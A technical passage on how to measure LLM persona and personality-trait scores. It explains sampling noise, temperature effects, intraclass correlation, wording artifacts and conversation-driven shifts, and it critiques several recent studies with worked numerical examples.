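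This choice also determines the sample size. Lin warns against treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants, because the resulting confidence intervals are too narrow. For a claim about personas in general, the sample size in the layout above is 10, the number of personas, rather than 1,200.

### More personas or more repeats

For the same 1,200 questionnaires, an assessor could test 25 personas with two repeats instead of 10 with five. This is better for a claim about personas in general because it samples more of them, and 600 cells with two repeats each are still plenty for estimating sampling noise. Using one repeat per cell would take fewer questionnaires, but noise would again be inseparable from effects specific to one cell.

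Many repeats can also be redundant. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30% of item-condition combinations produced the same score in all 50 runs.

Messing's results also support adding levels rather than repeats. In a safety benchmark with 141 items, using three prompts and three judge models instead of one of each lowered the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats lowered it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from spending the same budget on more questions and wordings.

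The best allocation depends on where the variation lies. In the safety benchmark, the choice of judge model was the largest source of variation, and prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Those results would be a poor guide for a study of personas whose scores shift by 6 points with the format of the prompt. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot to find the main sources of variation. A pilot with four personas, three situations, two wordings and two repeats requires 48 questionnaires, or 2,112 calls. If repeats hardly differ in the pilot but wordings do, the assessor can spend the rest of the budget on wordings.

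## Measuring sampling noise and wording effects

The amount of sampling noise depends on the temperature, and an assessor has to subtract this noise before estimating a wording effect.

### How temperature changes a trait score

For every token that could come next, a model computes a number called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*), summed over all tokens *j*

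Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. A low temperature magnifies the differences between logits, so the most probable token gets almost all the probability, while a high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most probable token instead.

An assessor who knows the option probabilities at temperature 1 can calculate them for another temperature *T* without the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers "I sympathise with others' feelings" with options 1 to 5 at probabilities 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.25. The assessor takes the square roots of these probabilities for temperature 2, or their squares for temperature 0.5, and then divides each result by their sum.

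| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 4.03 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 3.54 | 1.20 |

Temperature therefore changes the mean as well as the spread. As it rises further, the five options approach equal probability, which would give a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. High temperatures move every persona's mean towards the midpoint and make personas look more alike. If a second persona had the mirror image of these probabilities, the gap between the two means would be 2.00 points at temperature 0, 1.66 at temperature 1 and 1.08 at temperature 2, so scores from studies that used different temperatures are not directly comparable.

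At temperature 0, the software always picks 4 and ignores the other options, although they hold 55% of the probability. The zero spread therefore doesn't show that the model has a stable trait. Temperature 0 can also exaggerate a small wording effect. Suppose the model gives 4 a probability of 0.36 and 5 a probability of 0.34, and a new wording swaps those probabilities. The answer at temperature 0 jumps from 4 to 5, while the mean at temperature 1 rises only from 3.92 to 3.94.

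Testing at temperature 0 can also hide a large wording effect. If a new wording changed the probabilities in the table to 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10, the mean at temperature 1 would fall from 3.83 to 3.25, but the answer at temperature 0 would still be 4. If the score is supposed to describe how a model behaves in use, the assessor should test the model at the temperature people use.

### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

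The assessor can estimate the mean of 3.83 by averaging sampled answers. The standard error of an average over *n* samples is 0.96/√*n*, which is 0.43 for five samples and 0.10 for a hundred. Reading the five probabilities directly gives the exact mean from a single call.

Sampling is less wasteful than it looks from this comparison, because a trait score averages over several items. If nine items each have a standard deviation of 0.96 and the assessor asks each in a separate copy of the conversation, the noise in the trait score has a standard deviation of 0.96/√9 = 0.32. Averaging five repeats of each item reduces it to 0.14.

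Reading probabilities also has drawbacks. Some providers don't disclose them, and some of the probability may go to tokens that are not answer options, such as the first word of an explanation. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, read answer probabilities from 13 small models. The models typically gave 10 to 15% of the probability to tokens outside the scale, and two gave more than 30%. Researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the five options to sum to 1, which assumes that the missing answers would have resembled the others. If the options in the example held only 70% of the probability, the true mean could be anywhere between 2.98 and 4.18, depending on what the model would have answered in the other 30% of cases.

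Reading probabilities also works badly for models that reason in writing before they answer. The answer probabilities depend on that reasoning, so a single measurement reflects only one line of reasoning. The assessor has to sample the reasoning several times to find out how much the answers vary.

### How much of the variation is noise

Sampling noise is large or small relative to how much the personas differ. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between personas. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated it for eight models in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They compiled 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, such as age, occupation and political leaning, and asked each model to introduce itself as each persona three times, with the same prompt and at temperature 0.9. A model's three introductions for a persona therefore differ only because of sampling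 noise.

Xiao and colleagues computed the ICC for seven linguistic features, including length, variety of vocabulary and the rate of first-person pronouns:

ICC = (*MS*_between − *MS*_within) / (*MS*_between + (*k* − 1) *MS*_within)

*MS*_within is the variance among a persona's introductions, averaged over personas, *k* is the number of introductions per persona, and *MS*_between is *k* times the variance of the personas' averages. Noise makes these averages differ a little even if the personas are the same, and subtracting *MS*_within corrects for this. With three introductions per persona, an *MS*_between of 4 and an *MS*_within of 1, the ICC is (4 − 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.5.

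The ICC, averaged over the seven features, was highest for Qwen3-4B (0.505) and lowest for MiniMax-M2-Her (0.166). Differences between personas therefore made up about half the variation in Qwen3-4B's texts but about 17% in MiniMax-M2-Her's, where the rest was noise. The four models trained specifically for role-play all scored lower (0.166 to 0.275) than the four general-purpose models (0.328 to 0.505).

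An assessor can also use the ICC to calculate how many repeats are needed. The average of *n* samples has an ICC of *n* × ICC / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC). Raising this above 0.8 takes four samples for a feature with an ICC of 0.505 and 21 for one with an ICC of 0.166.

A high ICC can reflect formulaic writing rather than well-developed personas, because when there is little noise, even small differences between personas can produce a high ICC. In a sample of 500 introductions by Qwen3-4B, only 57% of the opening sentences were unique, and nearly 14% followed the same pattern once the researchers had replaced names and numbers with placeholders. Each persona also had only one prompt, so some of the variance between personas may be a wording effect. The figures describe writing style, which may be more or less consistent than a trait score. The ICC also depends on how different the chosen personas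 are, which is one reason studies attribute such different shares of variance to persona.

Questionnaires can give much more consistent results. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times each in Chinese and English. They asked the models to answer as themselves, without persona prompts. Most models answered each item similarly from one run to the next, and repeated runs of one model differed much less than runs of different models. Changing the language shifted the profiles more than repeating the questionnaires did.

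However, the models gave no valid answer to 13% of the items, even after retries. The rate ranged from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and was 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. An assessor who averages only the valid answers may therefore be comparing scores based on different items.

### Subtracting noise from a wording effect

Suppose an assessor tests one persona with four wordings of a questionnaire and runs each five times. The four averages are 3.9, 3.6, 4.1 and 3.8. Some of this spread is sampling noise. The expected variance of the averages is

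variance of averages = wording variance + noise variance / number of repeats

The variance of the four averages, dividing by one less than their number, is 0.043. If the noise in a single trait score has a standard deviation of 0.32, as in the nine-item example, it contributes 0.32²/5 = 0.020. The estimated wording variance is therefore 0.023, which is a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. Almost half of the apparent wording effect was noise. (Four wordings are too few for a precise estimate, and the subtraction can even give a negative number, which assessors usually report as zero.)

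Even after this correction, wording can matter more than temperature. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave about 5,000 multiple-choice questions to five models playing 41 personas. They used 48 combinations of four persona-prompt formats, four question formats and three temperatures. Results generally varied more with question format than with temperature.

They measured accuracy rather than traits, but one of their results is also relevant to trait scores. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B differed by only about 1 percentage point between two randomly chosen combinations. Yet of the questions it answered correctly under at least one combination, it answered only 42% correctly under all 48. An average can stay almost the same while many of the answers behind it change. For a trait score, this happens when some item scores go up and others go down.

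### Item order, paraphrase and reasoning

At temperature 0 there is almost no sampling noise, so any remaining variation comes from the prompt. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) relied on this for most of *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a study they call PERSIST. They collected more than two million responses from 29 models and used 23 of those models in the main experiments. They gave the models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

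In the basic experiment, the researchers asked the items one after another in a single conversation and repeated this in 250 random orders. They calculated the standard deviation of the answers to each item across the orders. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3. An item has a standard deviation of 0.3 if, for instance, the model answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 3 in the other 10%.

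The effect of this variation on a trait score depends on whether the items vary together. If nine items each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a particular order raises or lowers all nine by the same amount, the average's standard deviation stays at 0.3. The standard deviations of single items don't distinguish between these cases, so an assessor should also calculate how much the trait score itself varies.

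Further experiments compared this variability under different conditions:

| Change | Effect on the variability of answers to an item |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Lower |
| Rewording the items instead of only reordering them | Higher in the four largest models, no clear difference in the 19 smaller ones |
| Keeping earlier items and answers in the conversation | Lower in the four largest models, much higher in the smaller ones |
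| Reasoning before the answer | Higher |
| Adapting the items to language models | No clear difference |

Larger model size may reduce variation less than it appears to, because larger models also gave more extreme scores and, as Tosato and colleagues point out, answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

For the rewording experiment, the researchers used a language model to generate 100 paraphrases of each item, which two of them then checked and improved. Paraphrasing added variability only in the largest models, but the smaller models' answers already varied a great deal when the order of the items changed, so this result doesn't mean they coped well with paraphrasing.

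The history experiment compared paraphrased items in one continuous conversation with paraphrased items in separate prompts. The conversation contained only the questionnaire, so the experiment did not test how a quarrel or a change of topic would affect the scores. In the smaller models, one changed answer may have altered later ones, since Sandhan and colleagues found that some models imitate their earlier answers.

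The reasoning experiment used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. GPT-OSS, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, varied more the longer it reasoned. Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning than without it. Since the researchers also reordered the items, the extra variation may come from sampling noise, order effects or both.

At the same time, most of the models with available token probabilities became more certain of each answer. For example, if half of a model's lines of reasoning make it almost sure of a 4 and the other half make it almost sure of a 2, each answer will look certain even though the answers have a standard deviation of 1. An assessor who read the probabilities after only one line of reasoning would miss nearly all of this variation.

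To test whether the instability arises because the questions make little sense for a machine, the researchers adapted the items, replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied about as much as before, so questions about human experience are not the main cause.

Variability also differed between personas. In their appendix, Tosato and colleagues report that a Buddhist monk and a teacher varied less than the default assistant, a persona with schizophrenia varied more, and an antisocial persona did not differ significantly. Only one of the two clinical personas they tested therefore supports their general conclusion that misaligned personas are less stable. It matters more to an assessor that the noise and wording effects found in the default assistant may not apply to other personas.

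The amount of rewording matters too. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts that rewrote the questions tended to move three models' Big Five scores more than prompts that only changed a line about playing a role. Saying that scores are robust to rewording means little without saying how much the researchers changed.

### Comparing wording effects with persona differences

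A wording effect of 0.3 points is serious if personas differ by 0.2 points but minor if they differ by 2 points. Schwager and colleagues varied personas and wordings in one crossed design to compare wording effects with persona differences.

They took five personas from a public collection of fictional biographies. One is Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and DIY and sometimes puts off reviewing her finances. They then prepared five versions of each of four parts of the prompt:

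- The persona wording, which describes the same character in different words.
- The task instruction, which tells the model to rate the statement and answer with the symbol only.
- The item wording, such as "Is talkative" or "Has a lot to say".
- The option symbols, which run from 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e or x1 to x5.

Combining these versions gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and item, a set the researchers call the Prompt Variant Matrix. With five personas and the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, this makes 137,500 prompts per model.

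For each prompt they read the probabilities of the five options at temperature 1. They compared two sets of probabilities by their 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least probability one has to move along the scale to turn one set into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. To calculate it, one adds up the probabilities from the bottom of the scale and sums the differences. The two wordings from the earlier example, with means of 3.83 and 3.25, give:

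| | 1 | 2 or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Second wording | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The differences sum to a distance of 0.58, which is also the difference between the means, because the second wording shifts the whole distribution downwards. A distance of 0.58 on an item doesn't always mean that the score changed by 0.58, because the distance can be large even if the mean stays the same. For example, a model that always answers 3 is one point away from a model that answers 2 or 4 with equal probability, although both have a mean of 3.

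Rewording a prompt while keeping the same persona and item moved the answers by an average that ranged from 0.50 points for Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 points for Qwen3-0.6B. The answers moved less in larger models in the Llama and Qwen families, but not in Ministral or Gemma.

When the researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time, the task instruction and the option symbols had the largest effects in almost all models. Paraphrasing the persona or the item usually mattered less. But a lack of effect is not necessarily a good sign. Llama-3.2-1B hardly reacted to some changes because it did not use that part of the prompt at all.

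The researchers then calculated how much of the variation each part explains. For one item, they computed the total variation from the squared distances between all 3,125 prompts (625 for each of the five personas). The variation that remains among prompts with the same instruction is the part that the instruction does not explain, and subtracting it from the total leaves the part that it does. As a share of the total, this is the instruction's *R*². The artifact share combines these values:

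artifact share = *R*² of the four wording components / (*R*² of the four wording components + *R*² of the persona)

For most models and most items, the artifact share was above 50%. The persona explained almost nothing in the smallest models and more in larger ones, but even near 14 billion parameters the artifact share for some items was still above 50%. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artifact share was between 80 and 100% for most models.

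The artifact share can exceed 50% even when the persona is the largest single source of variation, because the formula compares the persona component with the sum of four wording effects. Suppose the persona explains 25% of the variation, the instruction 15%, the symbols 10%, the item wording 3% and the persona wording 2%. The artifact share is then 30/55, or about 55%.

A high artifact share does not necessarily distort comparisons between personas. If lettered options lower every persona's score by half a point, the gaps between personas stay the same. The gaps change only if the wording affects some personas more than others, as it did in the ADHD study. Schwager and colleagues did not estimate such interactions separately, so the interactions are included in the unexplained variation, which was large. The artifact share is therefore better evidence about the reliability of a single score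 than of a difference between two personas.

The choice of personas also affects the artifact share. A biography about yoga and photography does little to determine how a model answers questions about revenge or manipulation. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that this may have weakened the persona effect, especially on the Short Dark Triad. Five personas with strongly contrasting traits would have produced a lower artifact share.

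Some of the versions may not mean quite the same thing. In one paraphrase, Antonia's habit of putting off financial reviews becomes a struggle under "the heavy weight of economic pressure", which could change her answers to items about worry. However, persona wording was one of the weaker influences, so the main finding does not depend on it. Replacing 1 to 5 with A to E is much less likely to change the meaning, and it changed the answers more.

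In the crossed layout with four wordings, the versions should therefore differ in their instructions and option symbols as well as their item phrasing. Averaging a persona's scores over the versions then removes part of the wording effect. An assessor might also reverse the order of the options, which Schwager and colleagues did not test.

### Whether the readout inflates sensitivity

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers read the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On multiple-choice questions, the conventional method treats the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else. Hua and colleagues instead let the model write its answer and asked a judge model whether it matched the correct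 one.

The difference was large in some cases. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the conventional method. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under that method and 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, a scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. The improvement therefore requires a method that recognises what the answer means, but not necessarily a judge model.

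Some sensitivity to the template remained when people checked a sample of the answers. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, this happened for 48% of questions.

The objection applies only in part to trait assessments. A judge model can score "I'd mostly agree" as a 4, which removes errors due to formatting. But if the assessed model agrees under one wording and chooses the neutral option under another, more accurate scoring will preserve that difference. Trait items may also be more sensitive to wording than factual questions. A model that has learned a fact can assign almost all the probability to the correct option, whereas several options on a personality item often have similar probabilities, so a slight change in wording can change which is most likely.

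Schwager and colleagues reply that formatting errors cannot explain their results. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B assigned only 0.1% and 2.2% of their probability to tokens outside the scale, yet rewording moved their answers by about 0.6 points on average. This addresses the problem of missing probability well, but it leaves part of the objection unanswered, because a model's most probable first token may differ from the answer it would eventually write. The researchers leave open whether their result would hold for written answers.

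The PERSIST experiments partly fill this gap, because the models generated their answers and a program extracted the number. Tosato and colleagues discarded at most 0.35% of the runs in any experiment, and the answers still varied with the order and wording of the items. However, they used temperature 0, which can turn a tiny change in probability into a full-point change in the answer. Schwager and colleagues avoided that problem by using the whole distribution. Since neither weakness affects both studies, at least some of the sensitivity is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Rerunning the Prompt Variant Matrix with sampled, written answers would resolve much of this uncertainty.

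The studies also leave uncertain how far their results apply to larger and newer models. Schwager and colleagues tested only open models with up to 14 billion parameters and turned reasoning off. Xiao and colleagues included no general-purpose proprietary models. Tosato and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the reasoning experiment, without paraphrases or persona prompts. Hua and colleagues included small proprietary models from OpenAI and Google, but measured only whether the models' answers were correct.

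Shao and colleagues narrow the gap. They found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered consistently across repeats, and they also tried alternative prompts, but they did not use persona prompts. None of these studies crossed several personas with different instructions, item wordings and option symbols in a large proprietary model, so the artifact share for such models is unknown.

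## Measuring how the conversation moves the scores

To measure how much the situation affects a trait score, an assessor keeps the persona prompt and the questionnaire identical and changes only the conversation between them. The nurse persona might discuss chess with a user in one run and quarrel with the user in another, answering the same questions at the end of each.

### Preparing the conversations

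The assessor first has to decide who writes the conversation. In *Stick to your Role!*, an early study of this kind, Grgur Kovač and colleagues fixed only the user's opening message, such as "Tell me a joke." The model under test then exchanged three messages with a second copy of itself, which played a human user. This is realistic, but Gandalf and Gollum, two of the study's characters, will tell different jokes and so end up in different conversations.

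Scripting both sides of the conversation would give every persona the same text. But the assessor would then be writing Gollum's lines, and those lines might bring out a different persona from the one in the prompt. A compromise is to script only the user's messages and let the model write the replies. Each situation then needs several conversations, because an odd reply in a single conversation could be mistaken for an effect of the topic.

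The conversations should also have similar lengths. When Kovač and colleagues added nine topics to their original five, scores were less stable for topics with longer opening messages. Comparing a short chat about chess with a long quarrel would therefore mix the effects of topic and length.

### Rank-order and ipsative stability

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of score stability. Rank-order stability is the degree to which individuals keep their order on one trait. For example, the nurse might remain more agreeable than the examiner from one conversation to the next. Ipsative stability is the degree to which one individual's traits keep their order. For example, the nurse might remain more agreeable than extraverted.

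One can be high while the other is low. In this invented example, three personas take the same test after a conversation about chess (first number) and after writing a poem with the user (second number).

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4.4 → 4.2 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 3.0 → 3.1 |
| Examiner | 4.2 → 4.3 | 4.1 → 3.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Comedian | 4.3 → 4.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 | 3.2 → 2.9 |

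Every persona scores highest on agreeableness and lowest on extraversion both times, so ipsative stability is perfect. But the order of the personas changes on every trait. The rank correlation measures by how much:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of items ranked and *d* is the number of places each one moves. On agreeableness, the nurse drops from first to third and the other two each move up one place, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × (4 + 1 + 1)/(3 × 8) = −0.5. The correlation is 0.5 for conscientiousness and −0.5 for extraversion, so the average rank-order stability is −0.17. The three personas have almost the same profile, so small changes are enough to reorder them.

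A conversation can also reorder each persona's traits without changing how the personas rank on any trait. For example, if a quarrel lowered every persona's agreeableness by 2 points and changed nothing else, agreeableness would fall from each persona's highest trait to its lowest.

With more than two situations, the assessor calculates the correlation for each pair of situations and averages the results. Rank-order stability requires several personas, so an assessor who tests only the default assistant can calculate only ipsative stability. Neither measure detects a shift that changes every score equally. If a conversation lowers all nine scores in the table by a point, both correlations will be 1. The assessor should therefore also report how much the average score on each trait changed.

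### Chess, jokes and grammar

Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models, all since replaced by newer ones. They measured values rather than personality traits, using a questionnaire with 40 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to live in secure surroundings. The model rates how similar it is to each person, and its answers give scores for ten values, including benevolence, power and tradition. The researchers subtracted each persona's average answer from its scores to remove any general tendency to answer "like me".

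The models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books and, separately, 50 famous people. Before the questionnaire, each persona had a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, the Battle of Hastings or chess. These topics have little to do with values, so a stable persona should give about the same answers after each one. The model answered each questionnaire item in a separate copy of the conversation.

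Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the most stable model, followed in most comparisons by Qwen-72B. For context, the researchers took figures from two studies that measured people's values twice, years apart. The models' ipsative figures come from runs without a persona prompt.

| | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.43 (fictional), 0.50 (famous people) | 0.84 |
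| Qwen-72B | 0.24 (fictional), 0.46 (famous people) | 0.73 |
| People at 10 and again at 12 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| People at 20 and again at 28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

All the models had lower rank-order stability than the people, even though the comparison favoured the models. The people were measured years apart, while the models were measured across conversations on different topics. The models also played well-established characters, whereas children and young adults are still developing. Because of these advantages, Kovač and colleagues don't conclude from Mixtral's 0.84 that its values are as stable as a person's.

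The right human benchmark depends on whether the items concern the present moment or a lasting tendency. The models' 0.43 would be ordinary for momentary behaviour, where Fleeson found correlations of at most about .3 to .4 between different situations. But the values questionnaire covers what matters to someone in general, and few people would reorder their values after a game of chess.

Some of the instability may also come from randomness in the conversations rather than from the topic. Kovač and colleagues correlated scores only between different topics, which doesn't separate the two. If scores from two conversations about chess correlated at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.43 between chess and grammar would be 72% of the achievable maximum. An assessor should therefore run each topic at least twice and report the same-topic correlation as a baseline.

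Averaging over topics also helps. If topics are interchangeable, the formula for averaging repeated samples applies to them too. With a correlation of 0.43 between single topics, a persona's average over five topics should correlate at 5 × 0.43/(1 + 4 × 0.43) = 0.79 with its average over five other topics.

The researchers also checked whether the results held for choices. Models playing Tolkien's characters decided how many coins to give a beggar and what to do with a lost bag of gold, while models playing famous people decided how much time to spend on religious practices. Rank-order stability reached 0.68 for religion, 0.31 for the beggar and 0.16 for the gold. Part of the difference may come from the personas, because rank-order stability, like the ICC, depends on how different the chosen personas are. The famous people included two popes, the Dalai Lama and Joseph Stalin, and probably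 differed more in religious practice than in most things.

### Longer conversations

Mixtral's rank-order stability for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.16 after 43, with almost no decline over the last eight messages. Its ipsative stability hardly changed. This pattern, also seen in the example with the nurse, the examiner and the comedian, suggests that the characters were becoming more alike.

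To test this, Kovač and colleagues estimated a neutral profile by giving Mixtral the questionnaire with no persona prompt and no conversation. The characters' profiles moved closer to the neutral one as the conversations grew longer. The researchers conclude that the model gradually ignored the persona prompt. Measuring only ipsative stability would have missed this, because a character that has drifted to the neutral profile can still answer very consistently.

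Averaging over topics reduces random changes in the order of the personas, but it cannot restore differences that the conversation has removed. We also cannot tell from the scores whether each character weakened gradually or the default assistant replaced it, although a model's activations may help answer that.

### When the task changes too

Many applications vary the task as well as the topic. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models the same personas in surveys, essays, social media posts, single questions and short conversations. The personas came from four categories: happiness, occupation, personality and political stance. GPT-4o judged every text, for example as happy or sad, and the researchers calculated how evenly the judgments were spread:

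entropy = −Σ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*) / log *k*

*P*(*x*) is the share of texts with label *x*, and *k* is the number of possible labels. The entropy is 0 if all texts get the same label and 1 if all *k* labels are equally common. If eight of ten texts by a happy persona seem happy and two seem sad, the entropy is 0.72.

The personas were more consistent in surveys, essays and posts than in conversations. In conversations, the models showed no statistically significant difference in consistency between traits the prompt mentioned and traits it didn't.

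This doesn't necessarily mean that the personas changed. Reusens and colleagues count a persona as consistent only if it is recognisable, so they divided neutral texts evenly among the possible labels. Six happy texts and four neutral ones therefore count as eight happy and two sad, which also gives an entropy of 0.72, even though the persona never seemed sad. They also found that political views rarely came up in answers to questions about music. If a right-wing persona discusses jazz without expressing political views, that doesn't show it has moved to the left. An assessor should count such a score as missing rather than as a change.

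The study also used a scoring key for the surveys and a judge model for the other tasks, so the gap between surveys and conversations could come from either the task or the measuring instrument. The assessor could separate the two by giving the same questionnaire after an essay and after a conversation.

In the experiment that Harry and Feng cite, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026, *Personality Expression Across Contexts*) used the same measures in four settings: an ice-breaking chat, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. An agent prompted to be high or low in one of the Big Five traits talked to a partner with no personality prompt.

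According to a judge model, the high and low versions differed most in the ice-breaking chat and the joint decision, and less in the dispute and the conversation with the distressed partner. Counts of word types did not show this pattern. For example, the agreeable version scored about 10.3 on positive-emotion words and the disagreeable one about 4.6 in all four settings.

The disagreement may come from the judge. Han and colleagues gave it a description of the setting, so it could score a harsh demand more leniently in a dispute. Its scores may also reflect real differences that word counts miss. For instance, a task that calls for comforting someone leaves even a cold character less room to be rude. Rating the same transcripts with and without the description would show how much it affects the scores.

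The researchers also recorded how often the two agents reached an agreement:

| | Refund dispute | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 20% | 90% |
| Low agreeableness | 0% | 70% |
| High extraversion | 10% | 80% |
| Low extraversion | 20% | 40% |

For agreeableness, the setting raised both versions' rates by 70 percentage points and left the gap between them at 20, so there was no persona-by-situation interaction. For extraversion, the gap reversed, which looks like a strong interaction. However, all the rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be with ten conversations per group, so the introverted version's lead in the dispute may come from a single conversation.

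### Earlier answers as part of the conversation

Taking a questionnaire can itself change a model's trait scores. In experiments by Sandhan and colleagues, including the questionnaire history made answers more consistent but also moved the scores away from those the models gave when items were presented in isolation. The shift was largest in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. A more repeatable score is therefore not necessarily a better estimate of how the persona answers outside the test.

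Some measures of consistency can hide such a shift. In one of their new measures, Sandhan and colleagues subtract each run's mean from its scores and divide by the run's standard deviation before comparing runs. If every answer in one run is a point higher than in the others, the runs still count as perfectly consistent. Like the two correlations, this measure should appear alongside the change in the average score.

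A shift in scores is not always an error. When the researchers tested role-playing characters, keeping the earlier answers brought the scores closer to human ratings of those characters. The earlier answers may have helped the model stay in character. Separate copies of the conversation are still better for studying the effect of a quarrel.

### Life events

An assessor can describe a situation to the model instead of holding a conversation with it. In *PTCBENCH*, the model answers a personality questionnaire, is told that it is in a place such as a bar or is going through an event such as a divorce, and answers again. Each trait has a maximum score of 60. When GPT-4o-mini was told it was going through a divorce, its extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its agreeableness by 5.6, while its neuroticism rose by 11.6.

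Other results from the benchmark are unreliable. The published effects of life events on Claude Sonnet 4 match the human effects multiplied by a constant for each trait: 1.3 for openness and agreeableness, 1.4 for conscientiousness, and 1.5 for extraversion and neuroticism. The effects on GPT-OSS-120B follow the same pattern with other constants. Independent measurements could hardly produce this pattern. The paper's text also describes much larger changes for both models than these published effects. It says some locations raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores by up to 10 points, but in the detailed table every location's effect on a model is smaller than its standard error.

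The comparison with people also seems to use two different kinds of standard deviation. The researchers conclude that life events affect models far more than people, based on score changes divided by a standard deviation. For people, this is normally the standard deviation across individuals. A default model has no such population, so its standard deviation presumably comes from repeated runs, which differ very little at the benchmark's temperature of 0.2. Dividing by such a small number would explain why Gemini's extraversion appears to fall by 18.5 standard deviations after a divorce.

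The design of the prompt also makes the changes hard to interpret. In the second test, the prompt includes the model's earlier trait scores and some of its earlier answers. It also includes instructions to be itself and to immerse itself fully in the situation, and a statement that the place and the event might influence its reactions. Any of these additions could change the answers, whatever the event.

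In an experiment with preset personalities, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score fell by 1.6 to 1.8 points in all six locations when the prompt had set it high, and rose by 0.9 to 1.0 points in all six when the prompt had set it low. A bar and a workplace are unlikely to have the same effect on conscientiousness. More probably, something common to all the second prompts weakened the preset and moved the scores towards the middle.

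The locations can therefore serve as a control for the events:

| Preset neuroticism | First test | Change in the locations | Change after a divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 55.1 | −2.5 to −3.1 | −2.7 |
| Medium | 34.0 | about +0.6 to +1.1 | +3.6 |

For the highly neurotic persona, the divorce prompt had the same effect on the score as the restaurant prompt. For the moderately neurotic persona, the divorce prompt raised the score by about 2.5 to 3 points more than a location prompt did. A better control would be a prompt with the same instructions as the divorce prompt but an uneventful day in place of the divorce.

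### A state or compliance with the text

Even after this correction, a rise in neuroticism could have two explanations. One is a state change, in which the news of the divorce changed how the persona responds in general. The other is compliance, in which the model recognised what response was expected and answered the questionnaire as a distressed person would. A state change only requires that the persona's responses also shift outside the test, so the distinction does not depend on whether the model feels anything.

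A scale that measures states suits this question better than one that measures traits. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory has one of each, with 20 items apiece. In *Impact of COVID-19 on Mental Health of Chinese Residents*, respondents rated each item from 1 to 4, so each scale's total could range from 20 to 80. An assessor could give a model both scales after a neutral text, after a distressing story, and after the same story followed by a calming exercise.

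Ten of the state items describe negative feelings, and the other ten describe positive ones and are reverse-keyed, so a model that gives the same answer to every item scores 50, which counts as moderate anxiety. Random answers also average 50. If a story raises a model's score from 30 to 50, the model may be reporting anxiety, or its answers may no longer depend on the items' content. A score well above 50 requires agreeing with the negative items and disagreeing with the positive ones, which rules out the second explanation but does not rule out compliance.

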